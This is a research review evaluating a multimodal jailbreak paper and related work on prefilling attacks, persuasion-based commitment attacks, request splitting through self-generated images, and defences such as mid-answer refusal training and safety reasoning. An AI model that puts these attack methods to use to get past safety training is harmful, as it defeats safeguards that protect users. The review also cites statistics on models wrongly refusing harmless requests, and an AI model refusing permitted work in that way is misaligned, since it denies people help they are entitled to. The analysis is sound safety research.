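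The results by category don't suggest a special role for images either. Luo and colleagues wrote the disinformation requests to call for fabricated visual evidence, so a matching picture should matter more there than in hate speech, where the harm usually comes from the words. Yet on all five models, the attack raised success more on hate speech and illegal activity than on disinformation. On BAGEL, the gain was 14 percentage points for disinformation, 56 for hate speech and 61 for illegal activity. Part of the reason is that disinformation requests already succeeded more often without the attack. But on GPT-4.1 and BAGEL, a larger gain was still possible, since success on disinformation reached only 61% and 74% under attack. A jailbreak that works by getting round refusals would produce this pattern, because it can raise success most where the model normally refuses.

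### Are better reasoners easier to attack?

Luo and colleagues conclude that the models that reason best are often the most susceptible, because their stronger tendency toward logical consistency makes them stick to a bad plan. If true, this is worrying because it implies that the problem will grow as models improve.

The paper's results offer little support for the claim. In both pairs of commercial models, attacks succeeded less often on the newer one. The success rate was 66.26% for GPT-4.1 and 97.60% for GPT-4o. It was 88.90% for Gemini 2.5 and 89.90% for Gemini 2.0, a difference of about five requests, which is best read as no difference. The comparison with BAGEL, a small open model, fits the claim somewhat better, as attacks succeeded more often on three of the four commercial models than on BAGEL. But they succeeded less often on GPT-4.1, and BAGEL's answers under attack were more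 severe on average than those of either Gemini model.

A newer model isn't always better at reasoning, and the OpenAI pair is a poor test of Luo and colleagues' claim. OpenAI's developer page calls GPT-4.1 a non-reasoning model, meaning that it answers without a separate reasoning step, and OpenAI puts GPT-4o in the same group. When OpenAI compared the two with models that do reason first, the results went against the claim. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were all generally robust to the text jailbreaks. But in another test, where users tried to talk a maths tutor into giving away the answers, Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched off did better than Opus 4 with it on. None of these tests asked for a coordinated text and image, so a reasoning model could still be vulnerable to this attack.

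The choice of targets also limits how far the paper's results apply to current systems. When the paper appeared, the study of examples in prompts had already tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. GPT-5, which is newer than both of Luo and colleagues' OpenAI targets, gave harmful answers to 2.17% of the requests in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the lowest rate of the 16 models. GLM-4.6V had the highest rate, 78.38%, so robustness depends a good deal on how a developer trains its model.

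Luo and colleagues have made their code public, so the missing conditions should be fairly easy to run, especially on BAGEL. No one seems to have published a replication or reply yet.

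## Why would an early commitment shape what a model produces later?

Luo and colleagues explain their attack with an "internal drive for consistency", but they saw only the models' answers, so they could not measure such a drive. Experiments on text models show that what a model has already written changes what it writes next, sometimes enough to prevent a refusal. Most of the measured effects are local, though. A model tends to finish a sentence or continue a passage, which is weaker than a tendency to stick to a plan whatever the outcome.

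### How earlier text changes the odds of a refusal

For a prompt x and an answer of n tokens, y₁ to yₙ, the chain rule of probability gives:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

An autoregressive model generates each token based on the tokens before it, so once an answer has a compliant opening, the probability of a later refusal depends on that opening. The model receives the same tokens whether it wrote the opening itself or someone else inserted it at the same point, so the effect is the same. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of an opening by forcing the model to start with it.

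Suppose a model opens its answer to a harmful request with either a refusal or a compliant sentence. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Opening | Chance of this opening | Chance of harmful text after it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Compliant sentence | 10% | 80% | 8.0% |

The model gives a harmful answer 8.9% of the time, so it looks fairly safe. An attacker who can force the compliant opening raises that to 80% without changing anything inside the model. If more training cut the harmful-answer rate after a compliant opening from 80% to 5%, the normal rate would also drop, to 1.4%.

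Small differences in the chance of breaking off also add up over a long answer. A model with a 5% chance of breaking off at each of 20 sentences will finish the answer 36% of the time, compared with 82% if the chance is 1%.

The chain rule doesn't determine whether a plan makes a refusal less likely or more likely. Only experiments can settle that.

### Safety training on the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training at the time mostly changed how answers began. They compared the chat versions of two open models, Llama-2 and Gemma, with the base versions, which had no safety training. On 330 harmful instructions, the Llama-2 chat model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base version gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when they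 made it start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training evidently only has to make a model begin a refusal, because the base model can already continue one.

The reverse also held. Without an attack, the Llama-2 chat model gave almost no harmful answers. When Qi and colleagues forced it to begin with the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to answer harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

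They suggest that this weakness comes from the training examples. People who write example answers don't start to help with something harmful and then refuse. Reinforcement learning doesn't correct this, because it scores answers the model generates itself, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening to learn from.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer another explanation, which comes closest to turning the "drive for consistency" into something measurable. They say that a model has autoregressive consistency if, for any small ε, there is a position in the text after which:

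P(next token | prompt and text so far) > 1 − ε

If a base model can already predict the rest of a refusal almost perfectly from its opening, training has little to correct after that point and mostly changes the opening. To test whether base models can do this, Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability two base models gave each successive token. For both refusals and harmful answers, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off.

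This is evidence that an established text is easier to continue, but it doesn't meet the definition. Lyu and colleagues argue that probabilities of around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text, and they call their result a "soft" version of the property. Their proof limits late changes only when ε is small, and at 0.5 the limit is too loose to rule out any late change. The measurement also doesn't show that coherence overrides safety training, because these base models had none and most text becomes easier to predict as more of it is visible.

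Another of their experiments suggests that the most recent text influences the model most. They inserted a short harmful passage into a refusal, and the model could then continue with harmful content even after a long stretch of refusing. If the earlier refusal had influenced it more, the model would have gone back to refusing.

### Training models to refuse midway

Qi and colleagues also tried to fix this by training the Llama-2 chat model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal after up to 100 tokens, mixed with ordinary requests to keep the model useful. Forced openings of 5 to 40 tokens then succeeded only 2.8% to 4.5% of the time. The model became slightly less useful, with its win rate against a reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

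Later work extended the effect of training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did at positions 20 to 100, averaged over three models.

Longer openings can still get past this kind of training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested openings of up to 2,500 tokens, taken from the answers of a model deliberately trained to be harmful. On one benchmark, a 25-token opening cut the refusal rate of ordinary safety-trained models from about 100% to below 10%. Models trained to refuse midway through an answer did better, but their refusal rate fell to about 40% with a 500-token opening. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time with a 100-token opening.

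Zhang and colleagues' own fix requires no retraining. While the model is writing an answer, they periodically insert the marker that normally starts its turn and check whether it now refuses. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. In open models, a simple classifier that read the model's internal state at the inserted marker caught nearly all harmful answers at every length tested. It also cut the success rate of several jailbreak methods from over 50% to below 3%.

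The models' internal states therefore still contained a usable signal of harm while the models kept writing. If the same is true of UnifiedAttack, its plan may leave such a signal in place but keep a model from acting on it. This is a guess, because Luo and colleagues did not examine internal states.

These experiments also differ from UnifiedAttack because their forced openings were already harmful, while UnifiedAttack starts with a neutral plan. The experiments show that models tend to continue harmful text once it has begun, but they don't show that a neutral plan makes models begin it.

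### What happens inside the model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for planning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model from interpretable parts called features and traced which features led to each word. They then strengthened or suppressed those features in the original model to check whether its output changed as expected.

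Lindsey and colleagues studied a model writing rhyming couplets. Before the model started the second line, features for possible rhyming words were often already active, and they influenced both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the researchers artificially activated a different word in 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. This is good evidence that a plan can shape what follows, even when the model never writes the plan down. But the researchers found such plans in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model didn't always plan or because their method missed some plans. The plans they did find covered only a single line of verse.

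The same paper traces a jailbreak that disguises a harmful request. The model recognised the request as harmful only after restating it in its own words. By then it had started to answer, and partway through the sentence it had only about a 5% chance of switching to a refusal. A little later, grammar and consistency with the words already written made it almost certain to continue to the next punctuation mark. It refused at the start of the next sentence. The jailbreak worked somewhat better when the answer had fewer sentence breaks, which supports the idea that a new sentence gives the model an opportunity to refuse.

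In this case, the disguise got the harmful answer started and coherence delayed the refusal by about a sentence. UnifiedAttack may also combine disguise and coherence, since it too reframes the request. But the answers it elicits have several parts, with many sentence breaks at which a model could refuse. For coherence to explain the attack, it would have to delay refusal for much longer than it did here.

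This is one jailbreak on one model, and Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The method also can't trace what determines which earlier words the model attends to, and they think this accounts for an important part of the sentence-break effect.

### Pattern, format and plan

"Consistency" can refer to at least three tendencies, and Luo and colleagues' prompt could draw on all of them.

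After several questions with cooperative answers, a model is likely to continue the pattern and give another cooperative answer. The examples in the attack's prompt could have this effect even if the model never wrote a plan.

Developers train models to follow instructions, so a model told to write an outline, a text and an image description will usually produce all three, even if the outline has no influence on the content of the other two.

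If a model is *holding to a plan*, the content of the plan determines what it produces later. Replacing the plan with a different one should then change the answer, even if the examples and instructions stay the same. Luo and colleagues' explanation depends on the model holding to a plan in this way.

Experiments on small commitments are mostly relevant to the first tendency, and experiments that alter a written plan are relevant to the third. The structured-task framing in MMJailBench is relevant to the second, but the benchmark did not separate the effect of the required format from that of the rest of the wording.

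### Does a small commitment raise compliance?

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether persuasion techniques that work on people also work on GPT-4o mini. The model complied 19% of the time when asked directly for a mild insult, and every time when it had first given a milder one.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) followed this with a larger experiment, reported in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. In 126,000 conversations, they asked three models that reason before answering, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, for help making regulated substances. Across seven persuasion techniques, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% on average. The commitment technique, in which the conversation already contained an answer to an easier request of the same kind, had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47%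 to 83%.

The result doesn't show that the models were keeping a commitment, because they may have been copying a pattern. The comparison condition had no earlier exchange, so it lacked both a commitment to keep and a pattern to copy. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, points out that the earlier compliance was scripted. A fairer comparison would show the models the same question and answer as a quotation from someone else's conversation. If compliance rose just as much, copying would be enough to explain the result.

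Jordan's own experiment is further evidence against a general commitment effect. It covered nine models, including the three that Meincke and colleagues tested in 2026, and used 60 questions asking for a negative judgement about a type of institution. Answering a harmless factual question on the same topic beforehand made all nine models less likely to answer the target question, by 17.8 percentage points in a pooled estimate. On Claude Haiku 4.5, compliance fell from 29.8% to 0.3%. So one helpful answer doesn't commit a model to the next. Compliance may instead depend on how closely the earlier request resembles the later one, as one would expect if the model were continuing a pattern.

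In the main part of the experiment, each model first refused an extreme version of the question and then received the milder one. Compliance with the milder question fell from 24.7% to 1.7% on Gemini 3.1 Pro but rose from 29.3% to 65.8% on Claude Opus 5. Consistency with the earlier refusal alone doesn't explain both results, since it should have lowered compliance on every model.

Jordan suggests that models continue the policy stated in their last reply, and that a milder request succeeds if the earlier refusal didn't cover it. This would be a kind of consistency, but Jordan inferred it from the models' behaviour alone. The explanation could account for either a rise or a fall, so testing it requires predicting the direction in advance. All the questions in the main experiment came from one narrow family, and the result did not hold for refusals from standard safety benchmarks.

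The comparison with people goes back to a 1966 experiment by Freedman and Fraser on the foot-in-the-door effect. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) reports that the experiment divided 156 women into four groups, one of which answered a few questions about household soaps. Three days later, the researchers asked all the women to let a team visit their homes, a much larger favour. Answering the questions made women more likely to agree to the visit, and had a larger effect than only agreeing to answer them.

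Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman" and speculate that models learn it from human writing, in which people often follow through on commitments. The resemblance may be superficial. The women's earlier favour still influenced them three days later, whereas an earlier exchange influences a language model only if it is in the model's input or stored in some form of memory. Jordan concludes that techniques that work on people carry over to models "one model family at a time", so the analogy is a poor basis for predicting how an untested model will behave.

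### Does a written plan determine the answer?

The clearest evidence that models use their plans comes from mathematics. In *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026), models wrote a short analysis of each problem before planning and solving it. Replacing this analysis with one from a different problem lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 97.2% to 46.8%. An empty placeholder lowered it only to 94.2%, so the damage came mainly from the content of the replacement.

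*Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) reports a similar test on a diffusion language model, which refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing it from left to right. A separate autoregressive model wrote the plans. A plan with a plausible but wrong strategy lowered accuracy by 16.3 percentage points, while altered numbers lowered it by 1.1. The model apparently followed the plan's overall approach and worked out the details itself. Plans written for a different problem lowered its accuracy by 4.6 points, compared with about 50 for Qwen3-4B, so a plan's influence differs between systems.

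Longer reasoning has a less consistent effect. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) inserted false steps into the written reasoning of six open models and checked whether each model either followed the false step to its logical conclusion or explicitly corrected it and kept its original conclusion. On difficult science questions, the models did one or the other in only 46% to 58% of cases on average, and on easier factual questions in 49% to 68%. Their final answers also often differed from the conclusions of their reasoning. If the models had a strong tendency toward logical consistency, these percentages should have been much higher.

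Models may become harder to redirect as their reasoning gets longer. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted agents that were choosing moves on a grid and added a sentence saying that a different move was correct. The further the reasoning had gone, the less effect the sentence had (correlation −0.44). This looks like growing commitment, but it could also be sensible behaviour, since an agent that has nearly worked out its move has more reason to disregard a single contrary sentence.

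These experiments support part of Luo and colleagues' explanation, because they show that the content of a plan can change an answer. But following a maths plan doesn't conflict with safety training, so to test the rest, researchers would have to alter plans for harmful requests and measure how often the model still refused.

### From text to images

None of these experiments had a model produce images. *AURAL* (2026) reports the closest test, which used speech. A judge model rated 91.3% of 300 replies as fully carrying out the plan written before them. When the researchers paired plans with replies from other conversations, the figure was 6.0%. The replies matched their own plans, but both could reflect what the user had said. The researchers did not test whether changing the plan changed the reply.

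The chain rule applies to the image descriptions in UnifiedAttack because they are text that follows the plan. It doesn't describe how a diffusion image generator works, since the generator refines the whole picture at once and has no opening words that could shape the rest. A generator that outputs only images also can't stop partway and refuse in words.

In models that generate images token by token, such as Chameleon and Emu3, the early parts of a picture affect the later ones. We can't tell from the results on text whether this ever makes a harmful picture harder to stop. Researchers could start to test this by adapting the plan-swapping test from mathematics. They would give an image model a request together with a plan for a different picture, and see whether it follows the request or the plan.

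## When does planning make a model safer?

Planning can also make a model harder to attack, because the model's safety training on text can take effect before it generates an image. Experiments on two open models suggest that this sometimes happens, and other researchers have trained models to do it deliberately.

### Planning a picture before drawing it

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Unsafe by Reciprocity*, set out to show that the close link between understanding and generation makes unified models less safe. They test attacks in both directions, including some that use a generated image to help obtain harmful text. The relevant tests here are those in which the model's language ability shapes the image.

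Wang and Huang gave BAGEL and Janus-Pro, another open unified model, 2,215 prompts for sexual images. Some came from I2P, an older benchmark drawn from an online gallery of AI-made images. The rest came from the "borderline" and "explicit" categories of *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a newer benchmark by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025). In the direct condition, the model drew the picture directly from the prompt. In the planned condition, it first reasoned in writing about the picture and refined the prompt, following a template from BAGEL's developers. In the rewritten condition, Wang and Huang's own attack first made the prompt's visual content more literal and detailed.

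Three detectors then checked the images. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced an image each detector flagged as unsafe.

| Prompts, detector | BAGEL, direct | BAGEL, planned | BAGEL, rewritten | Janus-Pro, direct | Janus-Pro, planned | Janus-Pro, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, Q16 | 18.47 | 20.19 | 23.95 | 18.37 | 13.53 | 25.46 |
| I2P, NudeNet | 12.78 | 13.00 | 42.32 | 6.55 | 5.37 | 25.35 |
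| I2P, multimodal judge | 66.70 | 67.35 | 71.97 | 70.89 | 64.23 | 72.72 |
| Borderline, Q16 | 15.36 | 9.39 | 15.49 | 27.96 | 21.99 | 32.37 |
| Borderline, NudeNet | 48.62 | 47.29 | 60.77 | 43.98 | 30.72 | 45.08 |
| Borderline, multimodal judge | 93.26 | 88.07 | 90.62 | 94.14 | 81.44 | 94.36 |
| Explicit, Q16 | 23.75 | 18.73 | 22.65 | 32.98 | 24.54 | 35.09 |
| Explicit, NudeNet | 77.04 | 78.89 | 82.85 | 70.71 | 47.76 | 72.03 |
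| Explicit, multimodal judge | 95.25 | 88.65 | 93.67 | 97.36 | 81.00 | 97.10 |

On Janus-Pro, planning lowered all nine attack success rates. The largest drop was on explicit prompts, where NudeNet flagged 70.71% of images generated directly and 47.76% of those generated with planning. On BAGEL, five rates fell and four rose, so Wang and Huang overstate the result when they write that planning "consistently reduces" the attack success rate. But the four increases were at most 1.9 percentage points and could easily be due to chance, while four of the five decreases were between 5 and 7 points.

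These results count against the claim that a model's own plan leads it into harm. The test kept the underlying request the same and added a planning step, which is close to the comparison missing from UnifiedAttack. If plans generally made a model more likely to produce harmful content, the planned images should have been more harmful. The results also fit an unexpected result in UnifiedAttack, where the attack made BAGEL's answers to requests for sexual content slightly safer.

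These results don't refute the claim, though. The prompts mostly asked openly for sexual images, so the model could hardly plan the picture without encountering the harmful part. UnifiedAttack disguises its requests, so a model might plan its answer to them without encountering the harm. The experiment also tested only one kind of harm and produced only images, so it can't show how planning affects a coordinated answer, such as a scam message with a forged document.

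### Why the detectors disagree

The detectors flagged very different shares of the same images, largely because they detect different things. Of BAGEL's direct answers to explicit prompts, Q16 flagged 24%, NudeNet 77% and the multimodal judge 95%.

Q16 uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared numerical space, to compare an image with learned descriptions of inappropriate content. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that these descriptions cover inappropriate content in general, not nudity specifically, and therefore doesn't use Q16 on nudity. The low Q16 figures are thus weak evidence that the images were harmless.

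NudeNet detects exposed body parts, so it can miss a sexual scene in which everyone is covered. It can also flag harmless images. Wang and Huang counted an image as unsafe if NudeNet gave a probability above 0.5, whereas *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* used a threshold of 0.8 because lower thresholds produce many false positives.

The multimodal judge is a small model that checks whether an image contains the harmful content described in an accompanying text. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* introduced this method and reports 91.8% accuracy, using descriptions based on human annotations. I2P has no such descriptions, so Wang and Huang had GPT-4o write them, and the judge may be less accurate there. The judge flagged two-thirds of BAGEL's direct I2P images, while NudeNet flagged about one in eight.

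Comparing each detector's figures before and after planning makes more sense than asking which detector is right about the level. On Janus-Pro, all three detectors' figures moved in the same direction. On BAGEL's explicit prompts, NudeNet's rate rose slightly while the other two fell, perhaps because the plans toned down the scene but left the nudity in.

A lower rate could also mean the pictures got worse. A blurred or irrelevant image is less likely to be flagged, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* notes that a low flag rate doesn't show that the scene is still relevant. This is especially a concern for Janus-Pro, which had to follow a template made for BAGEL. If it handled the template badly, it may have produced muddled descriptions and poor pictures. Researchers could check this by running harmless prompts with and without planning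 and measuring how well the images match the prompts.

### Sanitising a request or amplifying it

Wang and Huang read the prompts from the planning step and found that they tended to be more neutral or sanitised than the originals. They think this partly explains the drop in unsafe images, and they describe the models' reasoning as an implicit safety filter. They don't say how many prompts were sanitised. A useful test would be to give the generator the rewritten prompts without the reasoning that led to them. If the images were just as safe, the milder wording would be enough to explain the drop.

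In models like BAGEL and Janus-Pro, planning may protect only by making the image description milder, since these models seem to draw something whatever the plan contains. In Uni-SafeBench, Peng and colleagues found that both models explicitly refused none of the unsafe requests for images. They attribute this to open unified models separating image generation from the part that can refuse in words.

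How much planning helps probably depends on the safety training of the part of the model that writes the plan. Peng and colleagues judged 46.3% of BAGEL's answers to malicious text requests unsafe in context, compared with 34.0% for Janus-Pro and 1.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, the language model on which BAGEL is built. They also measured how likely each model was to begin its answer with a word typical of a refusal. On 630 unsafe text prompts, the probability was 94.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 0.002% for BAGEL. BAGEL therefore seems to have lost most of its language model's safety training, which might be why planning helped it less than it helped Janus-Pro. This is only a plausible guess, because the comparison covers just two models.

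The same language ability can make a request worse. When Wang and Huang had the models amplify the visual content of the prompts, six of BAGEL's nine rates and eight of Janus-Pro's were higher than when the models drew the images directly. They left step-by-step planning out of this attack because they expected planning to trigger the models' safety training.

Most of the large increases were in NudeNet's results on I2P, which rose from 12.78% to 42.32% for BAGEL and from 6.55% to 25.35% for Janus-Pro. Many of the other increases were small. As scored by the multimodal judge, BAGEL's rates on borderline and explicit prompts fell slightly with amplification, though they were already above 93% and had little room to rise.

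It's also doubtful that the increases depend on a unified model. SneakyPrompt, an older attack that only changes the wording of a prompt, reached 38.23% on BAGEL and 21.16% on Janus-Pro by the same NudeNet measure. Having the model itself amplify the prompt added only about 4 points. An attacker could presumably get a similar result by having a separate language model rewrite the prompt. Most of the increase seems to come from the more explicit description, and consistency matters only in the ordinary sense that the generator draws what is described.

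### Training models to reason about safety

In these experiments, the safer images were a side effect of planning. Developers can also train a model to consider safety while it reasons. This approach goes back to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which argued that models fail partly because they must respond instantly and infer the safety rules from examples.

OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then showed the model the relevant safety rules alongside each prompt, collected answers whose reasoning referred to those rules, and removed the rules from the prompts. Training on these examples taught the model to recall the rules and apply them. The final stage was reinforcement learning, in which another model with access to the rules scored the answers.

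OpenAI reports that the resulting model, o1, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time and also refused fewer harmless requests. The second result matters because a model can always become safer by refusing more. But o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning about the rules.

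Improving both has proved hard in later work on open models. The table gives examples, with the first three rows from Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, and the last three from Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), *Safe in Its Own Words*. The two papers used different prompts, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

| Training method | Model | Harmful requests answered, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
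|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkSafe | Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 30.9% | 6.0% → 44.6% |
| RAPO | Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 17.7% | 21.2% → 49.9% |
| STAR-1 | GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% |
| Think-in-Safety | LLaVA-CoT | 58.1% → 2.8% | 30.7% → 71.7% |
| Self-guided training | LLaVA-CoT | 58.1% → 1.7% | 30.7% → 55.9% |
| Self-guided training | R1-OneVision | 60.3% → 2.6% | 33.4% → 58.7% |

Ri and colleagues tested nine methods on four open text models. Six methods retrained the model, and three inserted safety reminders into its reasoning. None of the 36 combinations lowered both error rates. Researchers who propose a method often report better results. *ThinkSafe* (2026), for example, reports that its training cut harmful responses from 38.21% to 9.63% on Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, while the model's reasoning accuracy rose. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because Ri and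 colleagues chose difficult ones.

Longer reasoning can also weaken refusals: Ri and colleagues found that switching on visible reasoning made three of the four models more compliant overall.

The models seem to settle on an answer before they appear to consider it. A simple classifier could use a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on other answers). The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. This resembles the finding that safety training in ordinary chat models mostly affects the first few tokens. Being able to predict the answer early doesn't prove that the reasoning is useless, since a model may recognise an obvious case at once. Some sentences in the reasoning did shift the outcome, nearly always in the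 direction they supported.

If a model makes its safety decision early, it may be better to train that early decision. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains models to decide before they start to reason. It reports a better balance between harmful answers and wrong refusals than two earlier methods, SafeChain and R2D, but the models still refuse a noticeable share of harmless requests in some settings.

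Safety reasoning is also less reliable when the harm is not stated directly. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a small reasoning model on harmful aims that it had to piece together from fragments. After either of two kinds of safety training, the model responded safely every time the harmful aim was stated directly, but less often when it had to infer the aim. The training also raised refusals on a set of harmless prompts from 1.6% to 41.2% with one method and 36.4% with the other. The weakness on inferred aims could help UnifiedAttack get past a model trained this way.

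### When the request includes an image

Yousaf and colleagues studied models that read images and reason in text before answering. Earlier methods trained such models to imitate a stronger model's safety reasoning, which made them so cautious that they misread harmless requests. When one such model was shown people playing basketball and asked whether "Shoot!!" was safe to say, it refused to answer because the word could be violent.

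Their own method trains the model on examples it writes itself. One instruction tells it to write reasoning that identifies the harm, and a second guides the final answer based on that reasoning. They tested the steps separately on LLaVA-CoT, which gave harmful answers to 58.1% of jailbreak prompts before this training. Training on examples with a general safety instruction and guided reasoning cut this to 29.9%. Guiding the final answer as well cut it to 1.7%, while wrong refusals on one benchmark rose only from 53.6% to 57.5%.

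A model can therefore reason well about safety and still give a harmful answer. In unified models, a plan that mentions a danger offers little protection unless it also changes what the model writes or draws. Unnecessary refusals also remained common, with the trained model refusing more than half of the harmless prompts on average. Those prompts were chosen to look suspicious, so the rate in everyday use should be much lower.

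Safety reminders also worked less well against harmful instructions in images. Yousaf and colleagues added a short warning to LLaVA-CoT's prompt. It cut the attack success rate from 55.6% to zero when the harmful instruction was written as text, but only from 70.1% to 51.5% when the same instruction appeared inside an image. Part of the gap may arise because LLaVA-CoT uses its multimodal reasoning mode only when given an image. A unified model that draws an interim image and then reasons about it might have a similar weakness, but the models in this study answered only in text.

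*SafeGRPO* (2025) trains a model to reason about both modalities before it answers, judging the image, the text and the combination separately. Judging the combination could catch a caption and a picture that look harmless on their own but are harmful together, although SafeGRPO applies this judgement to what the user sends, not to what the model is about to produce.

### Which conditions seem to matter

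Whether planning makes a model safer depends first on who decides what the plan is for. In Wang and Huang's experiments, the same two models wrote both the sanitised descriptions and the amplified ones, depending on their instructions. The attacker supplied the instructions for the amplified ones. In UnifiedAttack, the attacker's prompt also determines the shape of the plan. A developer can keep more control by building the planning step into the system. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes an image system in which a reasoning model rewrites each request before it reaches the generator. The model is meant to sanitise unsafe requests. The system's designers aim for rewriting that can only help. For that, the rewriter would have to follow their instructions even when the user's prompt contains other instructions.

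The plan must also take safety into account, which is hard for pictures. *OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for image requests that models wrongly refuse, includes a rewriting step meant to make a prompt safer while keeping as much of its original meaning as possible. The rewriter can't do both when the purpose of the request is harmful, and a strict rewriter may needlessly change a legitimate request. To limit such changes, *SPOT* (2026) replaces only the risky phrases in a prompt, but its safety check is whether the result would be suitable for toddlers. An accurate picture of a battlefield for a history book would probably fail that check. Producing a sanitised picture instead wouldn't count as a refusal, so refusal rates alone wouldn't reveal the problem. Wang and Huang used no harmless prompts in their planning test, so it can't show how often planning spoils a legitimate picture.

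Finally, a checker has to review both the plan and its output. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses a model to examine the prompt and the resulting image, then keep or rewrite the prompt. This can catch harm that appears only in the image. A unified model might be able to do this checking itself, since *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) reports that such models are good at judging whether generated images are harmful. The checker should also see the user's original request, because Peng and colleagues found that an edit is often recognisable as harmful only when viewed with the request.

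The timing of the check also matters. A filter that checked only UnifiedAttack's neutral outline would probably let the attack through, but a check on the full text and the image description could still block the image before generation starts.

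## Does reusing a model's own images make it easier to attack?

If unified models gave special weight to images they had generated themselves, an attacker could ask a model for a mild image and then feed it back to the model to obtain harmful text. Two studies report that attacks of this kind succeed about 90% of the time on some benchmarks, but their controls provide little evidence that it matters whether the model made the image. Both studies score only the final text, so they test whether a model can be made to write harmful text, but not whether it produces text and images that are harmful in combination.

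### Sending part of a request through a picture

Besides their experiments on reasoning before drawing, Wang and Huang tested an attack that goes from images to text. The target model splits a harmful request into parts that look harmless separately, draws one of them, and answers the rest with that image in its context. They ran the attack on BAGEL and Janus-Pro with 1,688 requests from five benchmarks, and used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to judge the answers.

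The table gives the attack success rate on three of the benchmarks, as a percentage.

| Input | BAGEL, AdvBench | BAGEL, HarmBench | BAGEL, SafeBench | Janus-Pro, AdvBench | Janus-Pro, HarmBench | Janus-Pro, SafeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 47.88 | 69.75 | 40.20 | 35.77 | 62.50 | 29.00 |
| Request with random noise as the image | 55.77 | 74.75 | 46.60 | 53.46 | 74.50 | 45.80 |
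| Request with an unrelated picture | 27.88 | 63.25 | 27.60 | 54.81 | 75.50 | 47.60 |
| Request with the model's own picture of it | 37.88 | 70.00 | 41.20 | 66.35 | 76.50 | 49.00 |
| Split request, all in text | 77.12 | 76.00 | 45.00 | 81.35 | 68.25 | 47.00 |
| Split request, one part drawn | 89.62 | 82.50 | 63.20 | 92.69 | 86.00 | 59.00 |

On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, splitting the request in text alone accounted for 70% of the attack's total gain on BAGEL and 80% on Janus-Pro. The text-only split also beat every other attack that Wang and Huang ran on that benchmark, including two that put the harmful instruction inside a picture.

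The drawing mattered more on some other benchmarks, accounting for most of the gain on SafeBench for BAGEL and on HarmBench for Janus-Pro. Averaged over all five benchmarks, drawing one part of the request added about 11 percentage points on BAGEL and 12 on Janus-Pro, and it never lowered the rate. Wang and Huang rightly conclude that splitting the request can't fully explain the attack. They also conclude that the loop between generation and understanding exposes a structural weakness of unified models, but to support that they would need to show that it matters where the picture came from.

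The control tests suggest that some of the gain may come from having any image at all. An image of random noise raised the success rate of the unsplit request on all five benchmarks, by an average of 7 points on BAGEL and 18 on Janus-Pro. On four of the five, noise raised the unsplit request's success rate on Janus-Pro by more than the drawing raised the split request's. The two effects may not be directly comparable, since the split request already succeeded more often and had less room to rise. Still, a meaningless image could plausibly have produced much of the gain on Janus-Pro.

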